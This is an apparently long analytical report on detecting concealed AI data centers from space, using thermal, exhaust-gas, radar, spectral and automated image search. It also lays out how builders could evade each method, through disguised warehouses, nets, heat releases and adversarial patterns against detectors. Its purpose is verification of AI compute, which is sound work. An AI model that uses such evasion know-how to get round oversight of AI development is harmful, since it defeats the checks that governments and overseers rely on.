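Most of a data center's heat leaves in air or water vapor, which a thermal camera hardly records. Suppose a 100 MW site has 5,000 square meters of cooling equipment that is 10°C warmer than its surroundings. Those surfaces radiate about 60 watts per square meter more than their surroundings, or 0.3 MW in total, so an analyst would have to estimate the site's power from the 0.3 percent that appears in the image.

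Exhaust temperature alone doesn't show how much power a site uses, because fans that move twice as much air can remove the same heat with half the temperature rise. Two sites with equal power could therefore look quite different in thermal images, and one site could change its appearance by running its fans faster. On a hot, dry day, evaporation can make the exhaust from cooling towers cooler than the air outside.

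The roof reveals even less. A well-insulated roof might lose 5 watts per square meter when the hall is 20°C warmer than the outdoors, which would warm its outer surface by about 0.4°C. For a whole hall at Abilene, that loss is roughly 0.2 MW out of 147 MW. A heated warehouse with the same insulation would look similar. At midday, a pale roof absorbs around 300 watts per square meter from the sun, 60 times the heat reaching it from indoors.

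Wind makes all of these readings less reliable because it cools warm surfaces quickly. A breeze that doubles the rate of heat loss halves the temperature difference in the image, even though the building's computing load is unchanged.

Many of these errors matter less if the analyst only wants to know whether a site is running. The emissivity of a chiller's casing stays about the same from week to week, so an analyst can compare two pictures of it taken at the same hour in similar weather. Pictures taken before dawn avoid reflected sunlight and most of the heat left from the previous day. If a row of chillers matched the temperature of its surroundings in March and is 10°C warmer than them in May, somebody has almost certainly switched it on. But if only half the chillers are warm, the site may be half full or may need only half of them on a cool night.

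Transformers can provide a second sign of operation because they turn a small share of the power passing through them into heat, and they give off more heat as the load rises. A warm substation beside a windowless building with no visible fans would suggest that the building is drawing power, though the substation might serve a neighbor.

### Warm water

Heat released into water is easier to detect in one respect, because water's nearly uniform emissivity makes a warm patch stand out. But currents dilute the heat, and the sea's surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier regions.

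Teague and colleagues calculated how fast a current would have to flow to keep the warming from a 200 MW seabed data center down to 0.3°C. They assumed that the heat mixes into a band of water 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep:

200,000,000 watts ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters per second

Coastal currents are usually faster than that. A 100 MW site on land that mixed its warm water into the same flow would raise the water's temperature by only 0.15°C.

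The heat is easier to detect in calm water. Teague and colleagues estimate that a 150 MW data center in a lake or sheltered inlet would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when a warm upper layer keeps the heat near the surface. The summer warming would probably be visible in Landsat images if the warm patch covered several pixels.

Satellites can detect warm-water discharges much larger than a data center's. They tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 km from its outfall, but the plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface in one place. Water released at depth would be harder to detect because it mixes and cools as it rises.

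Teague and colleagues don't think HotSat-2 would help, because it lacks the paired channels near 11 and 12 micrometers needed to measure absolute sea temperature. That objection is weaker where warm water comes out at the surface, because an analyst would then need only the contrast between the plume and the water beside it. HotSat-2's 3.5-meter pixels might show a narrow plume that Landsat would average into the surrounding water.

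### Exhaust gas from Colossus 2

Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so a satellite can estimate how much of it lies between the ground and space. NASA's TEMPO instrument makes these measurements every daylight hour over the contiguous United States, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km.

In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO to study the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. The average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 10 km of the plant was 50 percent higher in April–July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Wind speed fell by about 15 percent, which was too little to explain the increase.

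To turn the increase into an emission rate, they rotated each hourly image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two weeks. This lines up plumes that may be too faint to see individually. They subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived, added up the nitrogen dioxide across the plume at several distances, and multiplied by the wind speed. They then multiplied by 1.38 to account for nitrogen oxides other than nitrogen dioxide.

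Gauld and colleagues tested the method on seven American power plants with monitors in their smokestacks. On average, the true emissions were 1.78 times the satellite estimates, so they multiplied the Colossus 2 estimates by that factor.

The plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg per hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg per hour, with a peak of about 1,250 kg per hour in August. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of installed turbines. This suggests that xAI was not running all of them, which a count of turbines in a photograph could not have shown.

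The average was about 19 times the 47 kg per hour that Gauld and colleagues calculated from the plant's permit. But the permit covers 41 permanent turbines with catalysts that remove most of the nitrogen oxides, and construction was running late. By August, xAI had 69 temporary turbines at the site, and only 14 of them had catalysts in late July. The ratio therefore shows how much more the temporary plant emitted than the permitted one would have. At the permitted rate, TEMPO would not have detected the plant.

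A smaller plant could also go undetected, even without catalysts. The random error in a two-week estimate is around 213 kg per hour, so a source below about 400 kg per hour would be hard to distinguish from noise. At the study's figure of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour of capacity, roughly 450 MW of turbines would emit that much, while a 100 MW site would emit only 93 kg per hour.

The method also depends on knowing what else is nearby. Another power station stands 1.5 km from the Southaven turbines, too close for TEMPO to separate the two. Gauld and colleagues could rule it out because its smokestack monitors recorded emissions of only about 20 kg per hour. A secretive state would not share such records. A plume alone also doesn't show whether the electricity goes to computers, a steelworks or a city.

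This method also can't estimate the power of an unknown site. The 0.93 grams comes from dividing the measured emissions by the capacity of turbines that xAI had reported to regulators. An analyst who didn't know whether a plant had catalysts could misjudge its power by more than a factor of ten.

A data center that runs on grid power emits almost no exhaust except during occasional tests of its backup generators. The power stations that supply it may be hundreds of kilometers away and serve millions of other customers, and nuclear and hydroelectric stations emit no exhaust gases. Most large data centers use the grid, so exhaust detection applies mainly to sites whose owners could not get a grid connection or did not want one.

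TEMPO doesn't cover China, Russia or the Persian Gulf. Gauld and colleagues say that satellites in lower orbits could support similar work worldwide, though they pass over a site about once a day instead of measuring every hour.

### Covered designs that would still show

A louvered roof over ordinary chillers would probably not hide their heat from a camera like HotSat-2's. At 100 MW, the exhaust passes through about 2,200 square meters of louvers. If it warms them by 10°C, they would fill about 180 of the satellite's pixels. In Landsat images, the same louvers would raise the temperature of one pixel by 2.2°C if they were all inside it, and by less if they were spread along the building.

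Wall outlets, which might suit Amazon's enclosed designs, are harder to detect because the walls are almost invisible from directly overhead. From 30 degrees off vertical, a strip of louvers 4 meters high looks only 2 meters wide, which is narrower than a HotSat-2 pixel, so the camera would record about half of the strip's extra warmth. An image taken from the louvered side on a cold night might still show a faint line nearly 200 meters long. The open substation would be another target.

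Underground sites that use air for cooling would leave warm spots at the mouths of their shafts. A shaft 5 meters across fills between one and two HotSat-2 pixels, so an analyst looking at the right hillside could find 28 such shafts. Working mines also blow out warm air, especially in winter, and the analyst could not tell from the image whether computers or ordinary ventilation had warmed the air.

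Data centers are hardest to expose with these sensors when they run on grid power and either release their heat into deep or moving water, as the Lefdal mine does, or sit inside an industrial plant whose own heat would explain the warmth.

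## Radar and multispectral imaging against covers, paint and disguise

A data center that shows little heat to a thermal camera still needs a cover to hide its equipment. Radar responds to the cover's shape and metal content, and to small movements, while multispectral and hyperspectral cameras respond to the material on the cover's surface. These sensors can expose a net or a painted sheet, but they are much less effective against a data center inside a building with a real warehouse exterior.

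### How a radar image forms

A radar satellite looks to one side of its path and sends out thousands of pulses a second. For each echo it records the strength, the delay and the phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. The delay gives the distance to the object. How finely the radar can separate distances depends on the pulse's bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in it:

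Range resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

With a bandwidth of 300 megahertz, a radar can separate objects half a meter apart along its line of sight.

Detail along the flight path comes from the satellite's own movement. Its distance to each object shrinks and then grows as it passes, which changes the phase of the echoes in a pattern that depends on where the object is. These patterns are what allow software to imitate a very long antenna. Vattulainen, Lotti and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Spaceborne SAR Micro-Motion Measurement for Vibration-Based SHM*, give the result as:

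Along-track resolution = wavelength × distance ÷ (2 × satellite speed × observation time)

A radar satellite that moves at 7.5 km per second and observes a site 700 km away for 16 seconds forms an imitation antenna 120 km long. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, this gives a resolution of about 9 centimeters along the satellite's track. *Micro-motion extraction from land and maritime targets with spaceborne SAR* (Clemente, Vattulainen and colleagues, 2025) used an image of Glasgow with a resolution of 9 centimeters along the track and 73 centimeters across it.

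Because the satellite looks from the side, a smooth, flat metal roof reflects most of the radar pulse away from it and can look dark. But where three metal plates meet at right angles, the pulse bounces off each in turn and returns the way it came. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, a corner like this with edges one meter long can return as strong an echo as a perfectly reflecting sphere about 75 meters across.

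Industrial sites are full of such corners. In the port image in *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026), the bright spots lie along quays, the edges of storage tanks and angular machinery, while most of the scene is much darker. Walls that directly face the flight path also look very bright, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR*. A row of uncovered chillers would therefore stand out even at night or through cloud, but the glare from their casings would make the fans harder to count than in a sharp photograph.

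### Roofs, fabric and nets

In December 2020, the satellite company Capella Space released radar images in which Tokyo's skyscrapers looked transparent, and some news outlets reported that its satellites could see into buildings. Capella Space's *No, SAR Can't See Through Buildings* (2020) explains that the towers looked transparent because of an effect called layover. Radar positions each object by its distance from the satellite, and the top of a tower is closer to the satellite than its base. The top therefore appears shifted toward the satellite and overlaps whatever stands in front of the tower.

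An analyst can use layover to calculate a building's height from how far its roof edge shifts in the radar image, and then estimate the number of floors. If the radar looks down at 40 degrees from vertical, the roof edge of a building 15 meters high shifts by about 18 meters.

The pulse can't get through an ordinary metal roof. At these frequencies, the wave's strength falls by almost two-thirds within a thousandth of a millimeter of aluminum, and a half-millimeter roof sheet is hundreds of times that thickness. Concrete blocks less, but by standard engineering values a 20-centimeter slab lets through only about one part in 8,000 of the pulse's power, and the same slab weakens the echo again on its way out.

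Thin, dry materials without metal are different. Canvas, plastic sheeting and thin wood let much of a pulse through, so a fabric cover that hides chillers from an ordinary camera may leave them visible to radar. The signal has to cross the cover twice:

Remaining echo = (share of power passing the cover)²

If half the radar power gets through a cover each way, a quarter of the original echo remains, which is plenty to detect a metal object that reflects radar strongly. Rain weakens the signal because water absorbs and reflects radar waves.

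Longer radar wavelengths penetrate better but usually produce a less detailed picture. NASA notes that 3-centimeter waves mostly bounce off the top leaves of a broadleaf forest, while 23-centimeter waves reach large branches and trunks. Metal is a barrier at every radar wavelength. Even a metal mesh, which lets air through, blocks most of the pulse if its openings are much smaller than the wavelength.

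Radar-scattering camouflage nets contain fine conductive fibers, often stainless steel, that absorb part of the radar pulse and scatter part of it in many directions. In a radar image, the net hides sharp outlines and appears as a dull, grainy patch that resembles rough ground or vegetation. The US Army has used these nets as well as radar-transparent ones, which let troops operate their own radars underneath.

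A net that passes 10 percent of the power each way leaves 1 percent of the echo from the object below. Equipment 100 times brighter than its surroundings would no longer stand out, but a metal corner 10,000 times brighter would still stand out. The net also produces its own echo, and a patch that resembles shrubs may look odd in an industrial yard.

### Disturbed ground

Radar can reveal activity around a covered site even when it can't show the equipment. Coherent change detection compares two images taken from nearly the same position, using phase as well as brightness. For a small patch of matching pixels, the measure is:

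Coherence = |Σ a × b*| ÷ √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

Here a and b are the values of the same pixel in the two images. Each has a strength and a phase, and the asterisk reverses the sign of b's phase. Coherence is near 1 if nothing has moved and near 0 if the surface has been rearranged. Tire tracks can lower it even when the ground looks equally bright in both images.

In *Coherent Change Detection* (2006), Preiss and Stacy tested the method with an Australian military research aircraft. One pair of images taken 12 minutes apart showed track-like disturbances that may have come from sheep. In two further trials, they deliberately disturbed the ground with a rotary hoe and a lawn mower. The table gives the probability of detecting the disturbance made by the hoe.

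| Method | 24 hours apart, 1 false alarm in 20 | 2 hours apart, 1 false alarm in 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | 42 percent | Not detected |
| Coherence | 23 percent | 30 percent |
| Log-likelihood statistic, which uses brightness and phase together | 71 percent | 68 percent |

These rates look poor for an automatic alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 55 would produce about 18,000 false alarms in a square kilometer divided into one-meter cells. But a vehicle disturbs a connected line of cells, and an analyst can recognize the line even if many of its cells are missing.

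Satellites can now do this too. ICEYE's *See the invisible do the impossible* shows changes at the Mosul Dam in Iraq between images taken on consecutive days, and the company attributes them to a person or vehicle moving equipment. But wet soil can cause a similar loss of coherence. In NV5 Geospatial's *Comparing amplitude and coherence time series*, daily irrigation changed the readings over farm fields.

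For a hidden data center, the method would work best on bare ground, such as a track to a supposedly abandoned mine, because pavement holds few traces. On a roof, fan blades that had turned between the two images would lower the coherence, but the fixed casings around them probably return most of the echo. The Australian trials tested only soil and grass, so they don't show how well radar could separate the blades from the casings.

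### Ground movement over tunnels

Interferometry uses the same phase information to measure how far a surface has moved:

Movement along the line of sight = wavelength × phase change ÷ 4π

One full cycle of phase corresponds to half a wavelength of movement, or about 1.6 centimeters for a radar with a 3.1-centimeter wavelength. NASA describes the technique as accurate to about a centimeter. A long series of images improves the accuracy to millimeters, according to *Multi-temporal InSAR structural damage assessment*, in which Milillo, Giardina and colleagues applied the technique to London's Crossrail tunnels. Radar measurements of London from 2011 to 2017 show a winding band of ground settlement along the railway's route.

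London is a favorable place for this because its buildings reflect steadily for years and its tunnels run partly through clay. Engineers often model the dip over a tunnel as a bell curve:

Maximum settlement ≈ ground lost per meter of tunnel ÷ (2.5 × width of the curve)

A round tunnel 15 meters across, about as high as the entrances to Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou, would lower the surface by 47 millimeters if it were dug 30 meters deep in soft clay. This assumes a loss of ground equal to 1 percent of the tunnel's volume and a settlement curve about 15 meters wide. Radar could easily measure that much sinking. In hard rock at 100 meters, with a loss of 0.05 percent and a width of 50 meters, the same formula gives 0.7 millimeters. The formula was made for soft ground, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that radar would probably miss a deep hall in good rock.

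Trees make settlement even harder to detect, because moving leaves and branches change the radar phase unpredictably between images. If the builder reuses an old mine, as at Lefdal, there may be no new settlement to measure. Excavated rock and the roads used to haul it away are likely to be better evidence than movement of the ground above.

### Vibrating machinery

Radar might also detect machines running under a cover. If an object moves toward or away from the satellite during the observation, its image shifts along the flight path:

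Shift = speed toward the satellite × distance ÷ satellite speed

At a distance of 700 km, an object moving at 10 millimeters per second appears almost a meter out of place. A vibrating object appears to shift back and forth. Software can find the vibration's frequency by dividing one observation into many short, overlapping pieces and tracking the shift from piece to piece.

Vattulainen and colleagues tested this with satellites in nine trials. They mounted metal corner reflectors on mechanical shakers in open grass in Glasgow and Trento, and recorded the true motion with a sensor. The main frequencies were between 1 and 4 vibrations per second, or hertz (Hz), and the average movement toward and away from the satellite ranged from 0.10 to 10.43 millimeters. They identified the strongest frequency from the satellite data in every trial, but measured the motion itself much less accurately,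 with a typical error in speed of 20 to 69 percent of the peak speed.

The researchers also chose the software settings that best matched the sensor's record. An analyst looking at an unknown building would have no such record, but the researchers found that a small range of settings worked nearly as well.

Clemente and colleagues then tested real engines. Their satellite image of an idling van showed a vibration of 87 Hz, matching the strongest reading from a sensor on its hood, but not the two weaker ones at 29 and 58 Hz. On a ship, they measured a vibration of 36 Hz, the firing rate of each of its engines.

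The test most similar to detecting a concealed data center used radar on an aircraft. Pérez, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting synthetic aperture radar imagery for retrieving vibration signatures of concealed machinery*, enclosed a motor in a wooden housing with a chimney. The motor shook the chimney, and they could distinguish its vibration from that of two other objects. But they had attached an off-balance weight to the motor, and the method is reliable only if the signal is more than about 30 times stronger than both the noise and the echoes from the surroundings.

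Cooling fans would be harder to detect. If a small fan turns 15 times a second and shakes its casing at a peak speed of 2 millimeters per second, the casing moves only 0.02 millimeters each way, about a ninth of the smallest peak movement in the shaker trials. A chiller yard also has hundreds of fans running at similar speeds, surrounded by metal that produces strong echoes. A cover might not shake at all if the builder mounted it separately from the machines.

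Turning blades can leave a more direct signature. ICEYE has detected them on parked helicopters, but the signatures were barely visible from some directions, and a solid roof would block them. The European Space Agency funded some of the vibration research. Its *Innovative micro-Doppler processing and applications from SAR* describes checking whether an industrial plant is running as a future application, though even a clear detection would show only that machinery was on.

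### Green paint and living plants

Optical sensors can show whether a cover reflects light like the thing it imitates. People recognize a leaf mainly by its green color, but its most distinctive feature is a jump in reflectance just beyond the visible range. Chlorophyll absorbs most red light, while the leaf's structure strongly reflects near-infrared light. A healthy plant might reflect 5 percent of red light and 45 percent of near infrared. Many ordinary green paints and fabrics lack this jump.

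Analysts often express the difference as a vegetation index:

Vegetation index = (near infrared − red) ÷ (near infrared + red)

The healthy plant scores 0.8. A green tarpaulin that reflects 7 percent of red light and 10 percent of near infrared scores about 0.18, although the two may look alike in a color photograph.

Armies used this difference in the Second World War. Kodak developed an aerial film with layers sensitive to green, red and near-infrared light, which it reproduced as blue, green and red. Living plants came out bright red, while many green-painted objects came out blue or purple. The film became known as camouflage-detection film. It could also reveal cut branches once they had dried out and lost the reflectance of living leaves.

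Camouflage makers responded with better pigments. Chromium oxide green reflects much more near-infrared light than many other green pigments and can reproduce part of the jump. Imitating a leaf across a wider range of wavelengths is harder because dry fabric lacks the water in leaves, which absorbs strongly around 1.45 and 1.94 micrometers. Moisture in the air blocks much of the sunlight at those wavelengths, so satellites rely on the edges of the absorption bands.

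None of these tests will find false vegetation where a builder has covered a roof with soil and grass or dug into a planted hillside, because the plants are real.

### Hyperspectral searches

A hyperspectral camera records enough bands to compare the whole curve of reflected light with that of a known material. One common method treats each curve as a direction in a space with one dimension per band and measures the angle between them:

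cos(angle) = Σ(pixel × reference) ÷ √(Σ pixel² × Σ reference²)

A small angle means a close match, and uniform shade doesn't change the angle. The method works best when the analyst knows which material to look for. When the analyst doesn't, software can flag pixels that differ from their surroundings, but this also flags unusual roofs, vehicles and piles of gravel.

In 2006, researchers flew a hyperspectral camera with 3-meter pixels over the town of Cooke City, Montana, where they had laid out colored cloth panels and parked several vehicles. The Rochester Institute of Technology turned the images into a public blind test for detection software. Programs could find the largest panels with few or no false alarms, but the vehicles were much harder to find because they filled only part of a pixel and their paint was less distinctive. The researchers had also given participants the targets'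 spectra, measured beforehand, which a builder disguising a data center would not supply.

Satellite images are often coarser than those from aircraft. The table shows how many pixels would fit in a 2,200-square-meter cover, the area of louvered roof a 100 MW site might need.

| Satellite | Bands | Pixel width | Pixels in the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldView-3, visible and near infrared | 8 | 1.24 meters | About 1,430 |
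| WorldView-3, shortwave infrared | 8 | 3.7 meters | About 160 |
| Pixxel's Firefly satellites | More than 100 | 5 meters | 88 |
| Planet's Tanager-1 | More than 400 | 30 meters | Between 2 and 3 |

An analyst who already suspected the site could easily expose a crude green cover with WorldView-3. Tanager-1 can also record the effects of water in leaves, but a cover of this size might not fill even one of its pixels. The Firefly satellites take sharper images but don't record the longer wavelengths where those effects appear.

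False alarms are the main obstacle to a wide search. An area the size of Madison County, Mississippi, would fill about 2.1 million Tanager-1 pixels. If software wrongly flagged one pixel in 10,000, the county would produce about 210 false alarms. At 5 meters per pixel, it would fill 76 million pixels and produce about 7,600 false alarms, though many would be adjacent pixels on the same roof. An analyst could check most of a county's false alarms against ordinary photographs, but doing the same for a country the size of China would be hard.

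### Camouflage against several sensors

Modern military nets are designed to defeat several sensors at once. The US Army's Ultra-Lightweight Camouflage Net System combines printed patterns and infrared-reflecting pigments with materials that reduce heat and radar signatures. It has separate versions for woodland, desert and snow, because a surface that matches its background in one place can stand out in another.

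These nets are designed for vehicles, tents and command posts. Troops can move or replace the nets, which need to delay detection for only hours or days. A data center, however, stays in one place for years. A woodland net that matches its background in June may be conspicuous in January, and sunlight fades its pigments. The analyst can also wait for a different season, sensor or viewing angle.

Heat is harder to hide at the scale of a data center. A net can insulate a parked vehicle for a while, but a net over working chillers has to let their exhaust through, which warms the net.

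Analysts may also detect a large net by its combination of properties. It could reflect near-infrared light and scatter radar like a shrub but lack a shrub's water absorption. It would also cover an area that older images show as concrete. Imitating vegetation in one sensor's data is fairly easy, but each additional sensor restricts the materials a builder can use.

### A real warehouse

A data center built to look like another kind of building avoids most of these tests. If a builder puts computers and cooling equipment inside a standard warehouse with steel walls, a pale roof and loading docks, a spectral camera would correctly identify painted steel and roofing plastic, but ordinary warehouses have the same materials. Near-infrared imaging would not help, because no part of the building imitates vegetation.

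Radar would show a large metal box and could give the building's height but not its contents. Interferometry would find no tunnel. Vibration measurements, if they worked at all, might pick up fans on the roof, but many warehouses have those too.

Change detection would be more useful because it can show how people use the building. An unpaved yard with no fresh tracks for months would be suspicious at a supposedly busy warehouse. A builder could counter this by running a real distribution business in part of the building, so that real deliveries left tracks.

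The remaining clues are mismatches between the building's form and its function. Replacing the air once an hour in a warehouse of 45,000 square meters with a 10-meter ceiling takes 125 cubic meters per second. A hall of the same floor area at Abilene would need about 8,100 cubic meters per second, or 65 times as much, if it released all its heat in air warmed by 15°C. Its louvers would be made of ordinary metal but would be far too large for a warehouse. An analyst would be more likely to notice them in a sharp photograph taken from the side than in any radar or spectral image.

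## Tests of automated search and of attempts to fool it

An undeclared data center that no news story or permit mentions could be anywhere in a country. Nobody can examine every large building by eye, so software would have to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. Researchers have done little testing of such software on data centers, but they have tested it on other buildings and objects and have tried to fool it with printed patterns.

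### Joshua Clymer's classifier

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program called Data Center Classifier. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, it detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

The result suggests that software can recognize an ordinary data center with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't show at what size detection starts to fail, because the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, since a program that detects half of them would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

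The perfect score above 10 MW has a similar weakness. If a program detects all of the n sites in a test, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is:

Highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 14 percent for 20 sites and 3 percent for 100. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis. They give no false-alarm rate, which matters just as much, because a program that flagged every large building would detect every data center.

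The test also does not cover disguise. Guidi and colleagues could confirm American hyperscale sites in images partly because companies reuse standard building designs and put several such buildings on one campus. A program developed on these sites may be good at recognizing data centers that companies made no effort to hide, but much worse at recognizing others.

### Cooling towers on small buildings

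Detection is likely to get harder below about 10 MW, because the large cooling towers and water-cooled chillers that help identify a data center are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit into roughly 2,000 square meters but needs this equipment, which few other buildings of that size have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2018 US government survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

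The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears at data centers than elsewhere. Suppose that every data center in a search has a visible cooling tower. Seeing a tower then multiplies the odds that a building is a data center by about 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.43) if the building is above 18,500 square meters, and by about 33 (1 ÷ 0.03) if it is smaller.

These multipliers are rough. The 3 percent is an average across buildings of all sizes, so the share among buildings of 2,000 square meters could be quite different. The survey also counted buildings with any cooling tower, and an array of them is presumably rarer. Even so, 3 percent of a million small buildings is 30,000, so a tower can only narrow the search.

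A builder could weaken this clue by using a bigger building than the computers need. A half-empty building of 20,000 square meters with ten megawatts of computing would lose the advantage of compactness, but its towers would no longer look odd.

Smaller data centers don't need cooling towers. At about 1 MW, they tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, a data center fits inside a 12-meter container and can use the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

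### Nine hidden sites among 10,000 flags

The base rate is the share of all candidate buildings that really are hidden data centers. When it is very low, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a country has 1 million large buildings and 10 of them hide data centers. Software detects 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings:

Hidden sites flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

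Ordinary buildings flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, but that is still about 90 times better than picking buildings at random, which would be right once in 100,000 tries.

Whether 10,000 flagged buildings are too many depends on how they are checked. If an analyst spends half an hour on each, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work for one person, which an intelligence agency could easily spare. New high-resolution images of every building would cost millions of dollars. Sending inspectors to all 10,000 would be impossible under almost any treaty.

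Environmental regulators have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022) describes software that searches satellite images for livestock farms spreading manure on fields, so that officials can decide which farms to visit. The researchers wanted to keep the total number of false alarms low because each could lead to a wasted visit. They also spent considerable time training five people to recognize manure spreading in images, so trained reviewers may be scarce too.

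The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 percent may be optimistic. *Monitoring Spatial Sustainable Development* (2020) tested a solar-panel detector on about 10,000 locations in two German cities, without adjusting the sample to include more panels. False alarms made up about 4 percent of the locations in Düren and 40 percent in Bonn, which is more densely built. The researchers suspected that the software was confused by windows and other grid-like structures. Newer detectors are probably better, but the rates in the two cities differed tenfold, so a rate measured in one region may not hold in another. At 4 percent, the search for data centers would produce 40,000 false alarms.

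### Telling similar buildings apart

Software has long been better at recognizing distinctive places than plain buildings. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a program that sorted images into 63 categories with 83 percent accuracy. It scored at least 95 percent in 15 categories but only 24 percent for office buildings, which it confused with fire stations, car dealerships and barns. A data center disguised as a warehouse would also be hard to classify.

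Training a detection program on labeled examples of look-alikes can reduce false alarms. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a program that searched for excavators often mistook road graders for them. After the researchers retrained it with graders as a separate category, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 81 to 91 percent. The same approach could reduce false alarms from cold stores, since there are plenty of them to photograph. Training a program on disguised data centers would be harder, because analysts have few if any confirmed examples.

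General AI models can classify images without special training. In *GeoVision Labeler*, Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) used one model to describe each overhead image in words and another to choose a category from the description. Their best combination of models was 93 percent accurate at detecting whether an image contained buildings, 71 percent accurate at sorting images into 21 types of land use, and 57 percent accurate with 45 types. Combining the 21 types into five broad groups raised accuracy to 86 percent, which suggests that many of the errors came from mixing up similar types.

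Zhang and Wang's *Good at captioning, bad at counting* found that OpenAI's GPT-4V was also poor at counting objects in satellite and aerial images. An analyst estimating power from such a model's fan count would have needed to check the count by hand. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are better read as a minimum than as an upper limit on what AI can do in late 2026.

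A newer approach lets an analyst search a large area for a type of object without training a program to recognize it. *Lens* (2026) does this by scoring how closely each part of an image matches the query. But the scores are relative to the area searched, so an analyst couldn't compare a 0.45 in one province with a 0.45 in another, or set one threshold for a whole country. The study compared the results with land-cover maps and did not measure how accurately the system found individual objects.

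A search for brick kilns shows how much imagery a wide search for data centers would require. For *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1.3 million image tiles from South and Central Asia, at about 15 centimeters per pixel. If each tile is the standard 256 pixels wide, they cover roughly 1,900 square kilometers. China is about 5,000 times larger, so a search of the whole country would probably have to begin with coarser images or leave out most of the land.

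Software can also sort data centers by their records. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a model to look for AI sites based on details such as power capacity, rack density and type of cooling. Because many owners don't disclose what they run, the model treats an unlabeled site as unknown instead of assuming that it has no AI chips. Image software needs similar caution, since a training set of supposedly ordinary warehouses could include a hidden data center. The paper describes the model as a screen, not a definite way to separate AI sites from others. A secretive owner would also withhold most of the details the model uses.

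### Adding a second test

An analyst can cut the number of false alarms by requiring a building to fail two different tests. If the tests are independent, meaning that an ordinary building that sets off one is no more likely than any other to set off the other, their effects multiply:

New odds = old odds × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) for each test

With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, each positive test multiplies the odds by 90. One raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100, and two raise them to about 1 in 12. The table shows the effect on the same million buildings, with and without a disguise that lowers the detection rate.

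| Flagged by | Hidden sites | Ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 10,000 |
| Both tests, no disguise | 8.1 | 100 |
| Both tests, with one detection rate cut to 10 percent | 0.9 | 100 |
| Both tests, with both detection rates cut to 10 percent | 0.1 | 100 |

In the last case, the analyst would review about 100 buildings and probably find nothing. If the disguise cut both detection rates to 1 percent, the tests would flag hidden sites no more often than ordinary buildings, so a flagged building would be no more likely than any other to be a hidden site.

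If a builder can defeat only one test, the analyst could still find about nine of the ten hidden sites by following up every building that either test flags. This would also produce nearly 20,000 false alarms.

The choice of tests matters more than their number, because one disguise can weaken several tests at once. For example, enclosing the cooling equipment would weaken both a program that recognizes data centers in photographs and one that counts cooling fans. Thermal imaging is somewhat more independent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. But a builder who releases the heat elsewhere could defeat both the thermal and visual tests.

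An ordinary building can also set off both tests for the same reason. A cold store, for example, has visible cooling equipment that runs day and night. If a tenth of the buildings that set off one test also set off the other, using both tests would leave 1,000 false alarms instead of 100.

Analysts can use the electricity grid to look for data centers without relying on a building's appearance. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) divides the country into hexagons and uses nearby power lines, substations and power plants to help classify those that contain data centers. It labeled 40 hexagons as hyperscale areas and 151 as areas with smaller data centers, and left 3 uncertain. But each hexagon covers roughly 1,800 square kilometers, so analysts could use the method to decide which regions to search first but not which building to look at. The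 classification also started from areas where researchers already knew of data centers.

### Printed patterns on cars

A builder might try to fool the software without changing what the building is. Researchers have designed patterns that make image-recognition programs overlook an object that a person can still see plainly. Most experiments with overhead imagery have used vehicles, which are much easier to cover and photograph than buildings.

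Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed such patterns and put them on car roofs or on the ground around cars. They photographed the cars from a building at a height of 40 meters and from a drone at 60 meters. The detector scores each object from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a car. In the published examples, the patterns lowered the scores of three cars from above 0.9 to 0.32, 0.40 and, for the car with the pattern around it, 0.29. The researchers knew exactly how the detector worked and designed the patterns against it, an advantage that a state hiding from a rival's software might not have.

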